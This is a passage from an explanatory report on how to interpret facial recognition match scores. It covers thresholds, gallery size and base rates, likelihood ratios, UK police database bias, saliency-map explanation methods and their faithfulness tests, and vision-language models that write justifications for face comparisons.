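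Two vendors can also use similar-looking numbers for very different things. London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police use software from the Japanese company NEC. At a threshold of 0.6, Computer Weekly reports, it would wrongly match about one person in 6,000 against a watchlist of 10,000 faces. The UK's Police National Database uses software from another company, Cognitec. According to the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), a threshold of 0.70 on the Cognitec software let at least one stranger through in 32.6 percent of searches for people who were not in the gallery. That gallery was 18 times larger, but this would raise NEC's rate to only about 0.3 percent. Cognitec's 0.70 looks stricter than NEC's 0.6 and is roughly a hundred times more permissive. (The tests used different kinds of pictures, so the ratio is approximate.)

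Other scales don't run from 0 to 1. Idemia's algorithm, which is due to replace Cognitec's, produces scores in the thousands. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) found that every threshold from 3,052 to 3,981 perfectly separated right matches from wrong ones. A scale can also change between versions of one product. In US tests of fingerprint software, the threshold at which Innovatrics's algorithm wrongly returned someone in one of every 1,000 searches changed from 2,422,541 to 0.916, according to Biometric Update's *Thales makes strong debut in NIST’s FRIF fingerprint biometrics benchmark*.

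### Ten wrong candidates in ten million faces

Suppose police search a gallery of ten million people, with a threshold that gives a false match rate of one in a million. On average, ten strangers will score above it. Suppose also that the right person has an even chance of being in the gallery and that, if he is there, the system finds him 95 percent of the time. The average search then returns 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475 right candidates along with the ten wrong ones. Over many such searches, about 4.5 percent of candidates are right (0.475 out of every 10.475).

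With the same threshold and smaller galleries, the result is very different:

| People in the gallery | Wrong candidates per search | Share of candidates who are right |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 98% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 83% |
| 1 million | 1 | 32% |
| 10 million | 10 | 4.5% |

This calculation assumes that the false match rate is correct for this probe. The rate is an average over many pairs of people, and a blurred picture or a common type of face may produce far more false matches. The calculation also counts each person in the gallery once, treats all candidates above the threshold alike even though the top one is more likely to be right than the bottom one, and uses no other evidence about the case.

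The 50 percent chance of enrolment is also a guess, and it should probably be lower for the smaller galleries in the table. If the right person had a 10 percent chance of being among the ten million, the share of right candidates would fall from 4.5 percent to 0.9 percent. An investigator who doesn't know whether the culprit has ever been arrested should try several values for this chance.

A stricter threshold can make the result useful. In the ten-million search, 90 percent of candidates would be right if the false match rate were about one in 190 million and the system still found the right person 95 percent of the time. Idemia's perfect separation in the National Physical Laboratory's test suggests that some systems may achieve this on good photographs.

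### From a score to a likelihood ratio

The calculation so far uses only the fact that a candidate passed the threshold. A likelihood ratio can use the score itself. The ratio is the probability of getting such a score if the two pictures show the same person, divided by the probability of getting it if they show different people. A ratio of 100 means the score is 100 times as probable if the pictures show the same person as if they show different people. A ratio of 1 means the score doesn't help to decide between the two, and a ratio below 1 is evidence that the pictures show different people.

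*From understanding to justifying* (Durán, van der Vloed and colleagues, 2024) describes how forensic examiners compute a likelihood ratio. They collect pairs of pictures taken in conditions like those in the case, some showing the same person and some showing different people. The software scores every pair, and the examiners plot one curve for the same-person scores and another for the different-person scores. They then find the score from the case on both curves and divide the height of the same-person curve by the height of the different-person curve. The result is the likelihood ratio, and examiners can compute it without knowing what the network used in the pictures to produce its scores.

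The published averages and spreads for AdaFace are enough for an example, if we assume that both sets of scores follow bell curves. At a score of 0.51, the same-person curve has a height of 2.35 and the different-person curve a height of 0.0054. Dividing one by the other gives a likelihood ratio of about 430. A score of 0.40 gives about 20. A score of 0.25 gives 0.6, so it is slightly more typical of strangers, even though 0.25 is the recognition threshold that Rot and colleagues give for a version of this network. (Their threshold and these curves come from different photographs.)

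To get from a likelihood ratio to the chance that the match is right, we need the odds before anyone looked at the score:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

Suppose a camera films a theft from a locked storeroom, and only 20 people have keys. If they are equally likely to be the thief, the odds that any one of them did it are 1 to 19. Investigators compare one key holder's photograph with the video and get a score of 0.51, which has a likelihood ratio of 430. Multiplying the odds by 430 gives about 23 to 1 in favour, or a 96 percent chance that he is the thief. Now suppose the theft happened in the street, and all we know about the suspect is that he is one of a million men in the city. With the same score, the chance that he is the thief is only about one in 2,300. The score is equally strong evidence in both cases, so an expert who reports only "430 times more probable"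 has not told the court how likely the suspect is to be the thief.

The likelihood ratio is reliable only if the curves are based on suitable pairs. The AdaFace figure for strangers includes pairs of different sexes and ages. A fairer comparison would use strangers similar to the suspect in sex and age, and Durán and colleagues note that the examiner may choose the pairs partly by the visible characteristics of the person in the probe. If such strangers averaged 0.20 instead of 0.08, with the same spread, the likelihood ratio for a score of 0.51 would drop from 430 to 20. In the storeroom case, the chance that the key holder is the thief would drop from 96 percent to about 51 percent.

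The reliability of the ratio also depends on how many test pairs the examiner has. On the bell curve used here, only about one pair of strangers in 6,000 scores 0.51 or more. A laboratory with a few hundred test pairs would probably have none that scored so high, and the ratio of 430 would then depend on the assumed shape of the curve.

Voice examiners face the same problem, with more conditions to match. The two recordings may differ in microphone, background noise, echo, language, vocal effort or the speaker's health. Durán and colleagues describe a procedure in which examiners choose recordings that reproduce the conditions of the case and split them into two sets. They use one set to convert scores into likelihood ratios and the other to test the conversion. If examiners overlook a relevant condition, both sets will be wrong in the same way, so the resulting ratio could be too high or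 too low without the test revealing it.

DNA software starts from a statistical model of how genes vary in a population, rather than a network's similarity scores. Statisticians know what each parameter represents, and Durán and colleagues think this is partly why the model is widely accepted. But a DNA likelihood ratio needs prior odds just as much as one from a face comparison does.

### Searching millions is different from testing one suspect

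Two detectives might use the same software, set to a false match rate of one in a million. Detective Evans already has a suspect, whose car was near the scene, and compares his photograph with the probe. If the suspect is innocent, he has a one in a million chance of matching. Detective Ford has no suspect and searches ten million people, so at least one innocent person will almost certainly match. If each detective finds a match, both can truthfully report that it was made at a false match rate of one in a million.

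For both men, the likelihood ratio for passing the threshold is 0.95 divided by one in a million, which is 950,000. If the car gives Evans's suspect a one in ten chance of being the culprit, the match makes his guilt or presence practically certain, provided the false match rate holds for these pictures. Ford's candidate starts with a chance of one in 20 million (an even chance that the culprit is in the gallery, shared among ten million people). Multiplying the odds by 950,000 gives the same 4.5 percent chance as before, so he is probably innocent despite the match.

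A search also picks out the strangers with unusually high scores. If AdaFace's scores for strangers followed a bell curve even at the extremes, the highest-scoring of ten million strangers would score about 0.7, well above the average of 0.51 for two pictures of the same person. Commercial systems separate people much better, but the highest-scoring stranger in a large gallery will still look like a far more convincing match than a stranger picked at random.

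Ford's candidate can still become a strong suspect. Suppose phone records put him at the scene. If the culprit's phone was certainly there, and only one innocent person in 1,000 would have been there too, the odds that he is the culprit rise from about 1:21 to about 47:1. Evidence found after the search counts as much as evidence found before it, as long as it doesn't depend on the face match.

### What the US benchmark measures

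The best-known figures on large searches come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests vendors' algorithms and updates its results regularly. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) defines the miss rate as a function of gallery size, the number of candidates examined and the threshold. The false positive rate depends on gallery size and threshold. An advertised accuracy of "99.9 percent" is hard to interpret without these details.

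NIST uses different tests for investigation and identification. According to Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:N Identification*, a vendor's page of results, the investigation test has no threshold. The algorithm returns a fixed number of candidates, and the search counts as a miss if the right person is not first. The identification test applies a threshold and suits more automated decisions.

In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that its algorithm had come first in NIST's latest mugshot tests, including a search of 12 million people, and in the test that compares visa and border photographs. The company said it had cut its errors on that last test by more than 40 percent since its 2025 entry. The announcement gives rankings but no error rates, so it can't help anyone interpret a score.

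For cooperative people in controlled settings, the Federation of American Scientists puts errors in NIST's tests at about one in 1,000, depending on conditions, which is close to the 0.13 percent miss rate mentioned earlier for visa photographs. Neither figure measures how often a search returns a stranger, which depends on the threshold. Suppose a threshold let through one stranger in every 100 searches of 12 million people, a false match rate of about one in 1.2 billion comparisons, and still missed the right person only 0.13 percent of the time. If the right person had an even chance of being in the gallery, about 98 percent of the candidates returned would be correct. A match can therefore be very strong evidence when the algorithm is good, the threshold is strict and the pictures are clear. Gallery size still matters, since the same threshold on 120 million people would return a stranger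 in about one search in ten.

Poor pictures are a greater problem. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) attributes its low error rates to its images, which were mostly excellent mugshots of cooperative people, taken with an attendant present. Even so, NIST (2019) reported that for at least 5 percent of images, the right person often came first but with a score too low to distinguish a true match from a false one. Algorithms have improved since, but users with bad pictures must still make the choice described earlier between missing the right person and letting strangers through.

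Gallery quality matters as well as probe quality. Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%* reports that only 2 percent of police searches in Scotland return a potential match. The country's biometrics commissioner has warned that many custody photographs are too poor for effective matching.

Error rates also differ between groups. The Federation of American Scientists reports that face recognition systems have consistently done worse on women than on men and on Black people than on white people, and that many do worse on East Asian people than on white Americans. Idemia says its newest algorithm is in NIST's top tier for fairness in false positives. How much these differences matter depends heavily on the threshold, as the British police found.

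### The hidden threshold in the UK police database

The Police National Database holds about 19 million custody photographs, and police run about 25,000 face searches on it each month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The National Physical Laboratory tested the database's Cognitec software with pictures of 401 people, mostly actors and extras, with some police cadets. It built a gallery of about 180,000 custody images with equal numbers from six groups: Asian, Black and white women and men. It then ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the gallery and 3,914 for people who were not.

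With no threshold, the right person came first in 99.9 percent of the searches for people who were there. The threshold made a large difference to everything else:

| Threshold | Times the search missed the right person, per 1,000 searches for people who were there | Times the search returned a stranger, per 1,000 searches for people who were absent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 2 | 326 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 131 |
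| 0.80 | 10 | 27 |
| 0.85 | 26 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 81 | 0 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 finds eight more people in every 1,000 searches for someone who is in the gallery. It also makes a search for someone who is not in the gallery twelve times as likely to return a stranger. With the same picture, gallery and software, a person who scores 0.83 will appear on the candidate list at some thresholds but not others. An investigator who sees only the list cannot tell which threshold was used.

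At 0.80, searches with pictures of Black women who were not in the gallery returned a stranger 9.9 percent of the time. The figure was 0.4 percent for Black men, 0.1 percent for white women and zero for white men. If the right person has an even chance of being in the gallery and no search returns more than one stranger, a candidate returned for a white woman's picture is right 99.8 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent for a Black woman's picture.

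These rates can't be applied directly to the real database, which is about a hundred times larger than the test gallery. A setting that returned a stranger in 2.7 percent of test searches might return two or three strangers per search there. At a setting of 0.90, none of the 3,914 test searches returned a stranger, but the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,300, which would mean a stranger in about 8 percent of searches of the real database. The true rate could be even higher because many of the test pictures showed the same people.

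The real gallery also has a different mix of people. In the arrest figures that the National Physical Laboratory quotes, white men make up 69 percent of the six groups and Black women 1 percent. If the custody photographs have a similar mix, a far larger share of the gallery will be potential lookalikes for a white man than in the test, and a smaller share for a Black woman. The gap between the two groups may therefore be narrower in practice. The mix of people in the pictures police search with also matters. When the laboratory reweighted its 0.70 results to match the arrest figures instead of weighting the groups equally, Black women fell from 37 to 9 percent of the top-ranked strangers, and white men rose from 4 to 29 percent.

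Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. As Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, reported from internal documents, the National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold to reduce it. The share of searches that produced potential matches fell from 56 to 14 percent. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council soon reversed the change. (The police inspectorate dates the reversal to November 2024, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*.)

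It isn't clear how many of the lost leads were correct matches. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about seven in every 100 correct matches, but in police use it cut the number of searches that returned any result by three quarters. The pictures police search with may be much worse than the test pictures, so that many correct matches score poorly. Or many of the earlier candidates may have been the wrong people. The inspectorate found that both false positives and successful matches fell, but the published figures don't separate them.

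In a statement carried by DESIblitz, the police lead for the database defended the reversal as necessary to protect the public from people who could cause harm. The council also reissued its training and guidance, and the Home Office says a trained operator and an investigating officer must look at every potential match. These reviewers may well reject most of the strangers, but the experiments on human reviewers described earlier suggest they will miss some. Inspectors found in 2026 that investigators did not always corroborate a potential match before acting on it. The inspectors could not establish whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests.

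The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey the current threshold, but the published results narrow it down. The Home Office says the operational setting finds the right person in over 99 percent of searches if that person is in the gallery. In the laboratory's results, this corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where at least 2.7 percent of searches for people not in the gallery returned a stranger. In the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the deputy commissioner of the ICO, the data protection regulator, said the ICO had learned of the bias only the week before.

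Idemia's algorithm should be a large improvement. On the same test pictures, it made no errors for any group at thresholds between 3,052 and 3,981. But at a threshold of 2,010, it returned a stranger in 5 percent of searches for people who weren't in the database, so police could lose much of the benefit if they lowered the threshold to get more leads.

### What a user needs to know before interpreting a score

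Someone who receives a match score should ask for the following:

1. **The two pictures behind it.** In the New Jersey murder case described earlier, police searched with an Instagram photograph of a man whom an informant had named. As the facts in the New Jersey Supreme Court's *State v. Tybear Miles* (2026) make clear, the software did not compare Miles with the man in the surveillance video. Even a perfect score would show only that he was the man in the Instagram photograph.
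2. **The product, its version and its scale.** This includes whether the vendor has converted the original score into a percentage.
3. **The gallery.** The user needs its size, who is in it and a realistic estimate of the chance that it contains the right person.
4. **The threshold and the maximum number of candidates.** If an operator lowered the threshold after an empty first search, the user should know that too.
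5. **Error rates at that threshold.** They should come from pictures of similar quality and people of similar age, sex and ethnicity. (Whether a benchmark's rates apply to a particular case is a harder question.)
6. **The other candidates' scores.** If ten different people all scored between 0.90 and 0.91, at least nine of them are strangers to the person in the probe, which shows that strangers can easily reach such a score.
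7. **How the suspect came to police attention.** A man whom police suspected before the comparison starts with different odds from one whose name came out of the search.

If the error rates are missing, nobody can turn the score into a probability. Police should then leave the percentage out of their report and describe the person only as a candidate returned by the software.

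## Asking the system which features it used

When the error rates behind a score are missing, an investigator might instead ask which parts of the two faces produced the score. A face network keeps no record of this, so researchers have to find out afterwards, either by experimenting on the network or by working backwards through its calculations. They call these post-hoc explanation methods. Most produce a saliency map for each picture, typically with the most important areas in red and the least important in blue.

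### Hiding parts of a face and watching the score

One approach is to cover part of a picture, run the comparison again and see how the score changes. Lu and Ebrahimi (2023), in *Explanation of Face Recognition via Saliency Maps*, describe a method called S-RISE that does this many times over:

1. The software generates a random mask, which hides some parts of a picture and leaves others visible.
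2. It applies the mask to the first picture and leaves the second one alone.
3. The network turns both pictures into embeddings and compares them, which gives a score for that mask.
4. The software repeats this with 1,000 different masks.
5. It multiplies each mask by its score and adds up the results to get the map for the first picture.
6. It then masks the second picture instead and makes a map for that one.

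If s₁ is the score with the first mask and M₁ is the mask itself (1 for a visible pixel, 0 for a hidden one), the formula in step 5 is:

map = s₁M₁ + s₂M₂ + … + s₁₀₀₀M₁₀₀₀

A pixel gets a high value if scores tend to be high when it is visible. Suppose a network gives two pictures a score of 0.65, and we divide the first picture into four areas instead of thousands of pixels. Six masks each leave two areas visible:

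| Mask | Eyes | Nose | Mouth | Hair | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.15 |
| **Weighted sum** | 1.20 | 1.10 | 0.90 | 0.70 | |
| **Correlation with the score** | 0.68 | 0.38 | −0.23 | −0.83 | |

The sum for the eyes is 0.50 + 0.40 + 0.30 = 1.20, the highest of the four. In these invented scores, the eyes contribute 0.275, the nose 0.225, the mouth 0.125 and the hair 0.025. The weighted sums rank the areas correctly, but the hair's sum is more than half the eyes' sum, even though the hair contributes only about a tenth as much to the score. The software therefore has to rescale the map before anyone can read it.

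The last row shows a later method, CorrRISE. In *Towards A Comprehensive Visual Saliency Explanation Framework for AI-based Face Recognition Systems*, Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi (2024) replace the weighted sum with a correlation. It runs from 1, when the score is always higher with the pixel visible, to −1, when the score is always lower. They take positive areas to be similar in the two faces and negative areas to be dissimilar.

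That reading can be wrong. The mouth, for example, adds 0.125 to the score, so the two mouths do count as similar, yet its correlation is negative because a mask that shows the mouth has to hide two other areas, which are often more useful. CorrRISE's real masks, each made of ten black squares in random positions, should cause a milder version of the same problem, which may partly explain why its "dissimilar" areas so often fall on the background. Zhang and Günther (2026), in *FAME*, consider such results incorrect because the background doesn't influence the embedding.

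CorrRISE never masks both pictures at once, because a network can match two unrelated faces when both are partly covered. *Explainable Model-Agnostic Similarity and Confidence in Face Verification* (Knoche, 2022) describes xFace, a method that masks the pictures systematically instead of at random and maps how the distance between the embeddings changes.

### Tracing the score back through the network

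Software with full access to a network can calculate how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the score. This quantity is called a gradient, and computing it takes much less time than trying thousands of masks.

*Efficient Explainable Face Verification based on Similarity Score Argument Backpropagation* (2023) introduced a gradient method called xSSAB. According to Zhang and Günther, it multiplies the two embeddings slot by slot and splits the products into those above a threshold and those below it. It averages each group and traces each average back to the pixels, producing one map of similar areas and one of dissimilar areas. A related method, feature-guided gradient backpropagation (FGGB), traces every slot separately and combines the maps, giving more weight to slots whose products are further from the threshold.

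Both methods assume that individual slots are meaningful, which the earlier rotated embedding gives us reason to doubt. The rotation left every score unchanged, but it cut the third slot's contribution to Adams's score from 0.29 to 0.08 and raised the second slot's from 0.10 to 0.28. With a threshold of 0.2, xSSAB would count the third slot as evidence of similarity before the rotation and the second slot after it. Two networks that agree on every score could therefore get different maps. Masking methods don't have this weakness, because they use only the final score.

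Grad-CAM, an older method adapted from image classification, has a different problem. It stops at a late stage of the network, where the picture has shrunk to a coarse grid (7 by 7 in this case), and stretches that grid back over the face. This assumes that each cell reflects the pixels underneath it. Zhang and Günther tested the assumption on face networks of different depths. In the deeper ones, cells at the top of the grid drew on the centre of the face, so the stretched map could colour the forehead red when the information came from the nose.

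Their own method, FAME, is based on a technique for fooling networks. It changes the picture in 500 small steps, each chosen to lower the score, and then marks the pixels that changed most. FAME uses the whole score, so rotating the embedding makes no difference. But it finds the pixels where small changes would lower the score most, and these may not be the ones that contributed most to the match.

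### Frequency bands and named facial parts

A heat map assumes that the important information is in a particular place. Some of it may instead be in a particular level of detail, from broad patterns of light and dark down to sharp edges and skin texture. Huber, Boutros and Damer (2025), in *Frequency Matters*, split pictures into such levels, called frequency bands. They remove one band from both pictures, compare the pictures again and record how far the score moves:

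importance of a band = |original score − score without the band|

They then rescale the changes to add up to 1. If a score of 0.65 falls to 0.35 without the coarsest band, 0.55 without the middle one and 0.60 without the finest, the changes are 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05, so the coarsest band gets 67 percent of the importance.

The coarse bands mattered most in all the networks that Huber and colleagues tested. The researchers also compared four ethnic groups, using 24,000 pairs of pictures. Most of the networks relied more on coarse detail for African faces than for the other groups, and more on fine detail for Asian faces. When the researchers left African faces out of the training data, accuracy on those faces fell from 93 to 80 percent and the network relied on coarse detail even more. These comparisons could help a developer investigate bias, but the method is less useful in a single case because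 the formula ignores the direction of the change. An examiner therefore can't tell whether a band supported the match or counted against it.

In *Found in Translation*, Doh, Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues (2025) try to explain a network's face comparisons in terms that a person would use. They divide the face into 13 or 30 named parts, such as the nose or the left eye, and work out which parts generally matter to the network. They then remove those parts from both pictures, one at a time. If the similarity score falls, the part supported the match, and if it rises, the part counted against it. A language model turns the results into sentences. In user studies, participants preferred these explanations to ordinary heat maps, although that doesn't mean they would catch more wrong matches.

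Here, "the nose supported the match" means only that the score fell when the software removed the pixels around the nose, which is narrower than what an examiner would mean by the phrase. The network may not have measured anything that we would call a nose. The method also covers the same part of both faces, which Lu and colleagues avoid because it can create false similarities.

Removing one part at a time can also understate how much each part matters, since faces contain a lot of duplicate information. If the eyes and the mouth are each enough for a match, removing either one might barely change the score, and both would look unimportant. In *Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification*, Ozturk, Bhatta and colleagues (2025) trained a network on only the central quarter of each picture. It was right 99.7 percent of the time on an easy benchmark, compared with 99.8 percent for a network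 that used the whole picture.

### Checking whether a map is faithful

A map is faithful if it reflects what the network computed. Looking at a map can't show whether it is faithful, because a method could produce convincing maps just by colouring the middle of every face red. Face recognition researchers now have several tests for faithfulness.

The most common tests are deletion and insertion. In a deletion test, the software removes pixels, starting with those the map ranks highest, and tracks the score. If the map is right, the score should drop quickly. In the toy example, removing the eyes, nose, mouth and hair in that order takes the score from 0.65 to 0.375, 0.15, 0.025 and 0. The result is the average height of this curve, 0.22, and lower is better. A map with the areas in the opposite order would get 0.43. An insertion test starts with a blank picture and adds the highest-ranked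 pixels first, so a higher result is better.

Ozturk and colleagues ran both tests on pictures of the same person from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard set of photographs. They used ArcFace, a popular research network, and included a map with random values for comparison. The times are for one pair of pictures on an ordinary processor:

| Map | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Time |
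|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.658 | 0.658 | 0.11 seconds |
| xSSAB | 0.660 | 0.481 | 0.52 seconds |
| xFace | 0.787 | 0.282 | 61 seconds |

xSSAB was clearly better than random at finding pixels whose removal hurts the score, but no better at finding pixels that are enough to produce it. On a second set of photographs, which includes side views, its insertion result was slightly worse than random. xFace did much better on both tests but had to run the network 2,260 times for one map. At that speed, explaining a list of fifty candidates would take about 51 minutes. And although xFace was good on average, Ozturk and colleagues found individual pairs on which it did no better than chance.

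In May 2026, Zhang and Günther compared five methods, using accuracy instead of the raw score as their measure. They used three versions of AdaFace. With the largest one and frontal photographs, the results were:

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 91.9 | 86.4 |
| Grad-CAM, elementwise version | 96.7 | 70.2 |
| CorrRISE | 96.8 | 86.5 |
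| FGGB | 91.4 | 69.1 |
| FAME | 96.7 | 65.7 |

CorrRISE has the best insertion result and the worst deletion result, so whether it counts as the most or the least faithful method depends on the test. On pictures from surveillance cameras, deletion results with the same network ranged from 58 to 71 for people close to the camera, but only from 51 to 55 for people far away. The tests are therefore worst at separating good maps from bad ones on the kind of picture that police often have.

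Neither comparison is neutral. Zhang and Günther find that FAME does best overall, Lu and colleagues find that CorrRISE makes the best maps of similar areas, and Ozturk and colleagues put their own network ahead of both methods in the first table. The measures also differ between papers. Lu and Ebrahimi define insertion and deletion as the share of pixels they have to add or remove before the network changes its decision, so lower is better on both tests. In the deletion test, they had to remove 45 percent of the pixels when S-RISE used 10 masks, 26 percent with 100, and 21 percent with either 500 or 1,000.

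What replaces the removed pixels matters too. Zhang and Günther point out that a black square adds sharp edges that weren't in the picture, while blurring may leave enough information for a modern network to use. Either way, the network has to judge pictures unlike those it was trained on, and a drop in the score may partly reflect that. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of medical imaging, warns that the results also depend on the size of the removed pieces. It also cites work in which several explanation methods performed about as well as random rankings when researchers removed the important pixels and retrained the network.

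Another check is to replace the network's settings with random ones and make the map again. If the map hardly changes, it can't be explaining the network. Lu and colleagues did this with CorrRISE, and the maps turned into nonsense. Lu and Ebrahimi got the same result for S-RISE by loading settings from networks trained for other tasks. This check rules out a method that colours the middle of every face regardless of the network, but a map that passes can still show the wrong features.

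Some direct evidence also suggests that the maps can be sensible. In Lu and Ebrahimi's tests, S-RISE highlighted the eyes of people in face masks and the nose and mouth of people in sunglasses. It is harder to know what a map should highlight on an uncovered face. In one search result that Lu and colleagues show, CorrRISE and xFace attribute the top match to the nose and beard, xSSAB to the eyebrows and FGGB to the nose. An examiner who had only one of these maps would have no reason to suspect that the others differed.

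Anyone who plans to rely on a map should therefore ask for its insertion and deletion results for that pair, the same results for several random maps, and a map from a second method. If the maps from the two methods disagree, the report shouldn't name the feature that produced the match.

### What a map looks like when the match is wrong

The published examples suggest that maps of wrong matches mostly look like maps of correct ones. Maps would be most valuable if the two looked different. In an example from Lu and Ebrahimi, the network mistook a stranger for the person in the probe, and the map highlights the eyes and mouth. Lu and colleagues show two such mistakes, and both maps highlight the nose and mouth and show no significant dissimilar areas. All three maps look much like those of correct matches but are paler.

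The paleness adds little to the score as a warning. S-RISE's final step adjusts the maps according to how much the two scores differ, so a paler map partly reflects a lower score. The paleness is also visible only because the researchers placed the wrong match next to a correct one, and an investigator trying to identify a stranger has no correct match for comparison.

In another example, Lu and colleagues gave ArcFace and AdaFace the same images of two different people. ArcFace wrongly matched them, and its map showed strong similarities and hardly any differences. AdaFace correctly rejected the match, and its map showed strong differences. Each map is a reasonable account of its network's decision, but an examiner who saw only the ArcFace map would find the wrong match more convincing.

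Ozturk and colleagues studied false matches more systematically, using their own network, which compares faces patch by patch. The most important areas in pairs of strangers were usually the nose and eyes, and blurring those areas lowered the score sharply. Blurring had a similar effect on pairs showing the same person, so this test doesn't separate right matches from wrong ones either.

We should expect this even from a perfectly faithful map. A map might show that the nose contributed most to the match between the probe and Baker, but it wouldn't show whether one man in three has a nose like that or one in ten thousand. To find out, someone would have to compare the probe with many other people, which is how examiners arrive at error rates and likelihood ratios.

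A map also doesn't show whether the picture holds enough information to identify anyone. Software usually scales each map to its own highest value, so something will be red even if the face is a blur. CorrRISE's correlations don't depend on the size of the scores. Halving every score in the toy example would lower the original match from 0.65 to 0.325, but the eyes would still get 0.68 and the nose 0.38. And if two brothers have the same nose, a map can correctly highlight it even though the identification is wrong.

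Masking is more useful for questions about a specific part of the picture. Operators sometimes paste another person's features over a poor probe, as the New Jersey brief described. If the operator pasted in eyes, an examiner could cover them and run the search again. If Adams drops from first place to four hundredth, the match probably depended on someone else's eyes, and police should not use it. If he stays first, the result is only mildly reassuring, because the pasted eyes may have affected how the operator cropped or edited the rest of the picture. The same test works for a hat, glasses or a second face at the edge of the frame.

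Masking is less useful for explaining why a system rejected someone. Photographs of two strangers already get a low similarity score, so covering part of a face barely changes it. On one set of photographs, CorrRISE scored 80 and FGGB 45 in the deletion test for maps of dissimilar areas, where lower is better. Lu and colleagues reduced CorrRISE's score to 64 by filling the gaps in one picture with pixels from the other.

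### When a language model writes the explanation

A paragraph about the shape of the jaw is easier to put into a police report than a heat map. Vision-language models, which take in pictures as well as text, can write such a paragraph for any two faces. How much the paragraph explains about a match depends on whether the same model made the match.

The model that explains a match is often not the one that made it. *Foundation versus Domain-specific Models* (2025) asked three commercial models to explain AdaFace's results. GPT-4o pointed to sensible features, such as eyebrow thickness and nose shape, and sometimes corrected AdaFace's mistakes. Gemini failed to produce meaningful explanations. But GPT-4o had no part in AdaFace's calculations, and its disagreements with AdaFace show that it was comparing the faces itself. Its answer may be useful as a second opinion, but an investigator can't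 use it to find out why AdaFace matched the faces.

Training a model specifically for the task doesn't solve this. *VerLM* (2026) describes a model that compares faces and explains the result. Its training explanations were written by a language model from captions of the pictures, then checked by people. None of this material came from the calculations behind a match, so the model learned to write what a reader would accept as a good description of the differences.

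In *MLLM-based Textual Explanations for Face Comparison*, Sony, Jain and Ross (2026) come closest to testing whether the text is faithful. They gave vision-language models the scores and decisions of a conventional face recognition system along with the pictures. This improved the models' decisions about whether the faces matched, but did not consistently make their explanations faithful. The models also mentioned facial features that nobody could verify or that weren't there, according to a summary in *Vision Language Model Fusion for Explainable Face Recognition* (Estrada-Real, Alapatt and colleagues, 2026).

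Sony and colleagues also propose measuring the strength of written explanations with a likelihood ratio, as is done for scores. In an invented example, a model writes "similar jawline and eye shape" about 60 percent of same-person pairs and 50 percent of pairs of strangers. The phrase then has a likelihood ratio of 1.2 and is almost worthless as evidence, even when the description is accurate. This test doesn't require knowing how the model works, but it measures whether the text helps to identify people, not whether it describes the model's reasoning.

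In August 2026, Estrada-Real and colleagues published a much larger experiment. They gave four open models 200,000 pairs of photographs and asked for a similarity score from 0 to 1 and a written justification. With the threshold set to make false matches and missed matches equally common, the best model, Gemma, was wrong 1.3 percent of the time and the best conventional network 5.6 percent. Something in the set-up may have held the conventional networks back, because one of them, AdaFace, also did badly here but was right 99.8 percent of the time on the same collection in the tests by Lu and colleagues. At a strict false match rate of one in 10,000, however, Gemma missed 21 percent of true matches and the conventional networks about 6 percent. One likely reason is that these models tend to give scores in steps of 0.05, which leaves few possible thresholds at the top of the scale.

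The explanations were least helpful when Gemma gave a high score to photographs of two different people. It gave one such pair a score of 0.92 and described their eyes, noses and mouths as nearly identical. Estrada-Real and colleagues judged this explanation to be specific, consistent with the score and based on what was visible in the pictures. The faces did look alike, so a reader who checked every statement against the photographs would have found nothing wrong.

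The models also seem to have written their justifications after reaching a decision. In the example that the researchers print, the score comes before the justification. These models write one small piece of text at a time, so the score was already fixed when the justification began. The justification therefore could not have contributed to the comparison, though it could still describe it accurately.

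An examiner could test an explanation by covering the feature it names and getting a new score. If the model attributes a match to the chin and the score stays at 0.92 with the chin covered, the explanation is doubtful. Estrada-Real and colleagues instead read the explanations for a few selected pairs and judged them by eye, because nobody has a correct explanation to compare them with.

They did test whether the explanations add information, by giving the results of two models to a third model that made the final decision. The best combination was wrong 1.17 percent of the time with only the two scores, and 1.22 percent with the scores and the explanations. When the third model could also see the pictures, adding the explanations changed the lowest error rate from 1.08 to 1.06 percent. The explanations made almost no difference to accuracy, although they could change individual decisions.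 When one model gave a score of 0.95 and another gave 0, the model that read their explanations usually followed the lower score.

Written explanations can still expose some mistakes. In one pair, both pictures showed the same person, but the first also contained a second face. Two of the models rejected the match, and one of them described the faces as those of a man and a woman. A human reader could have seen that this model had probably compared the wrong face, which a score of 0.1 would not have shown. In another crowded picture, Gemma used the other models' explanations to detect that they had compared the wrong people. An explanation that clearly doesn't fit the photographs is therefore a good reason to investigate, though a good fit is weak evidence that the match is right.

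### What someone with a closed product can run

Police forces and defence experts usually work with commercial software that they can't open. The methods differ in what they require:

| Method | What it needs from the system | Work for one pair of pictures |
|---|---|---|
| S-RISE and CorrRISE | A score for each edited picture | 2,000 comparisons with the usual settings |
| xFace | A score for each edited picture | 2,260 runs of the network |
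| Frequency bands | A score for each edited pair | One comparison per band |
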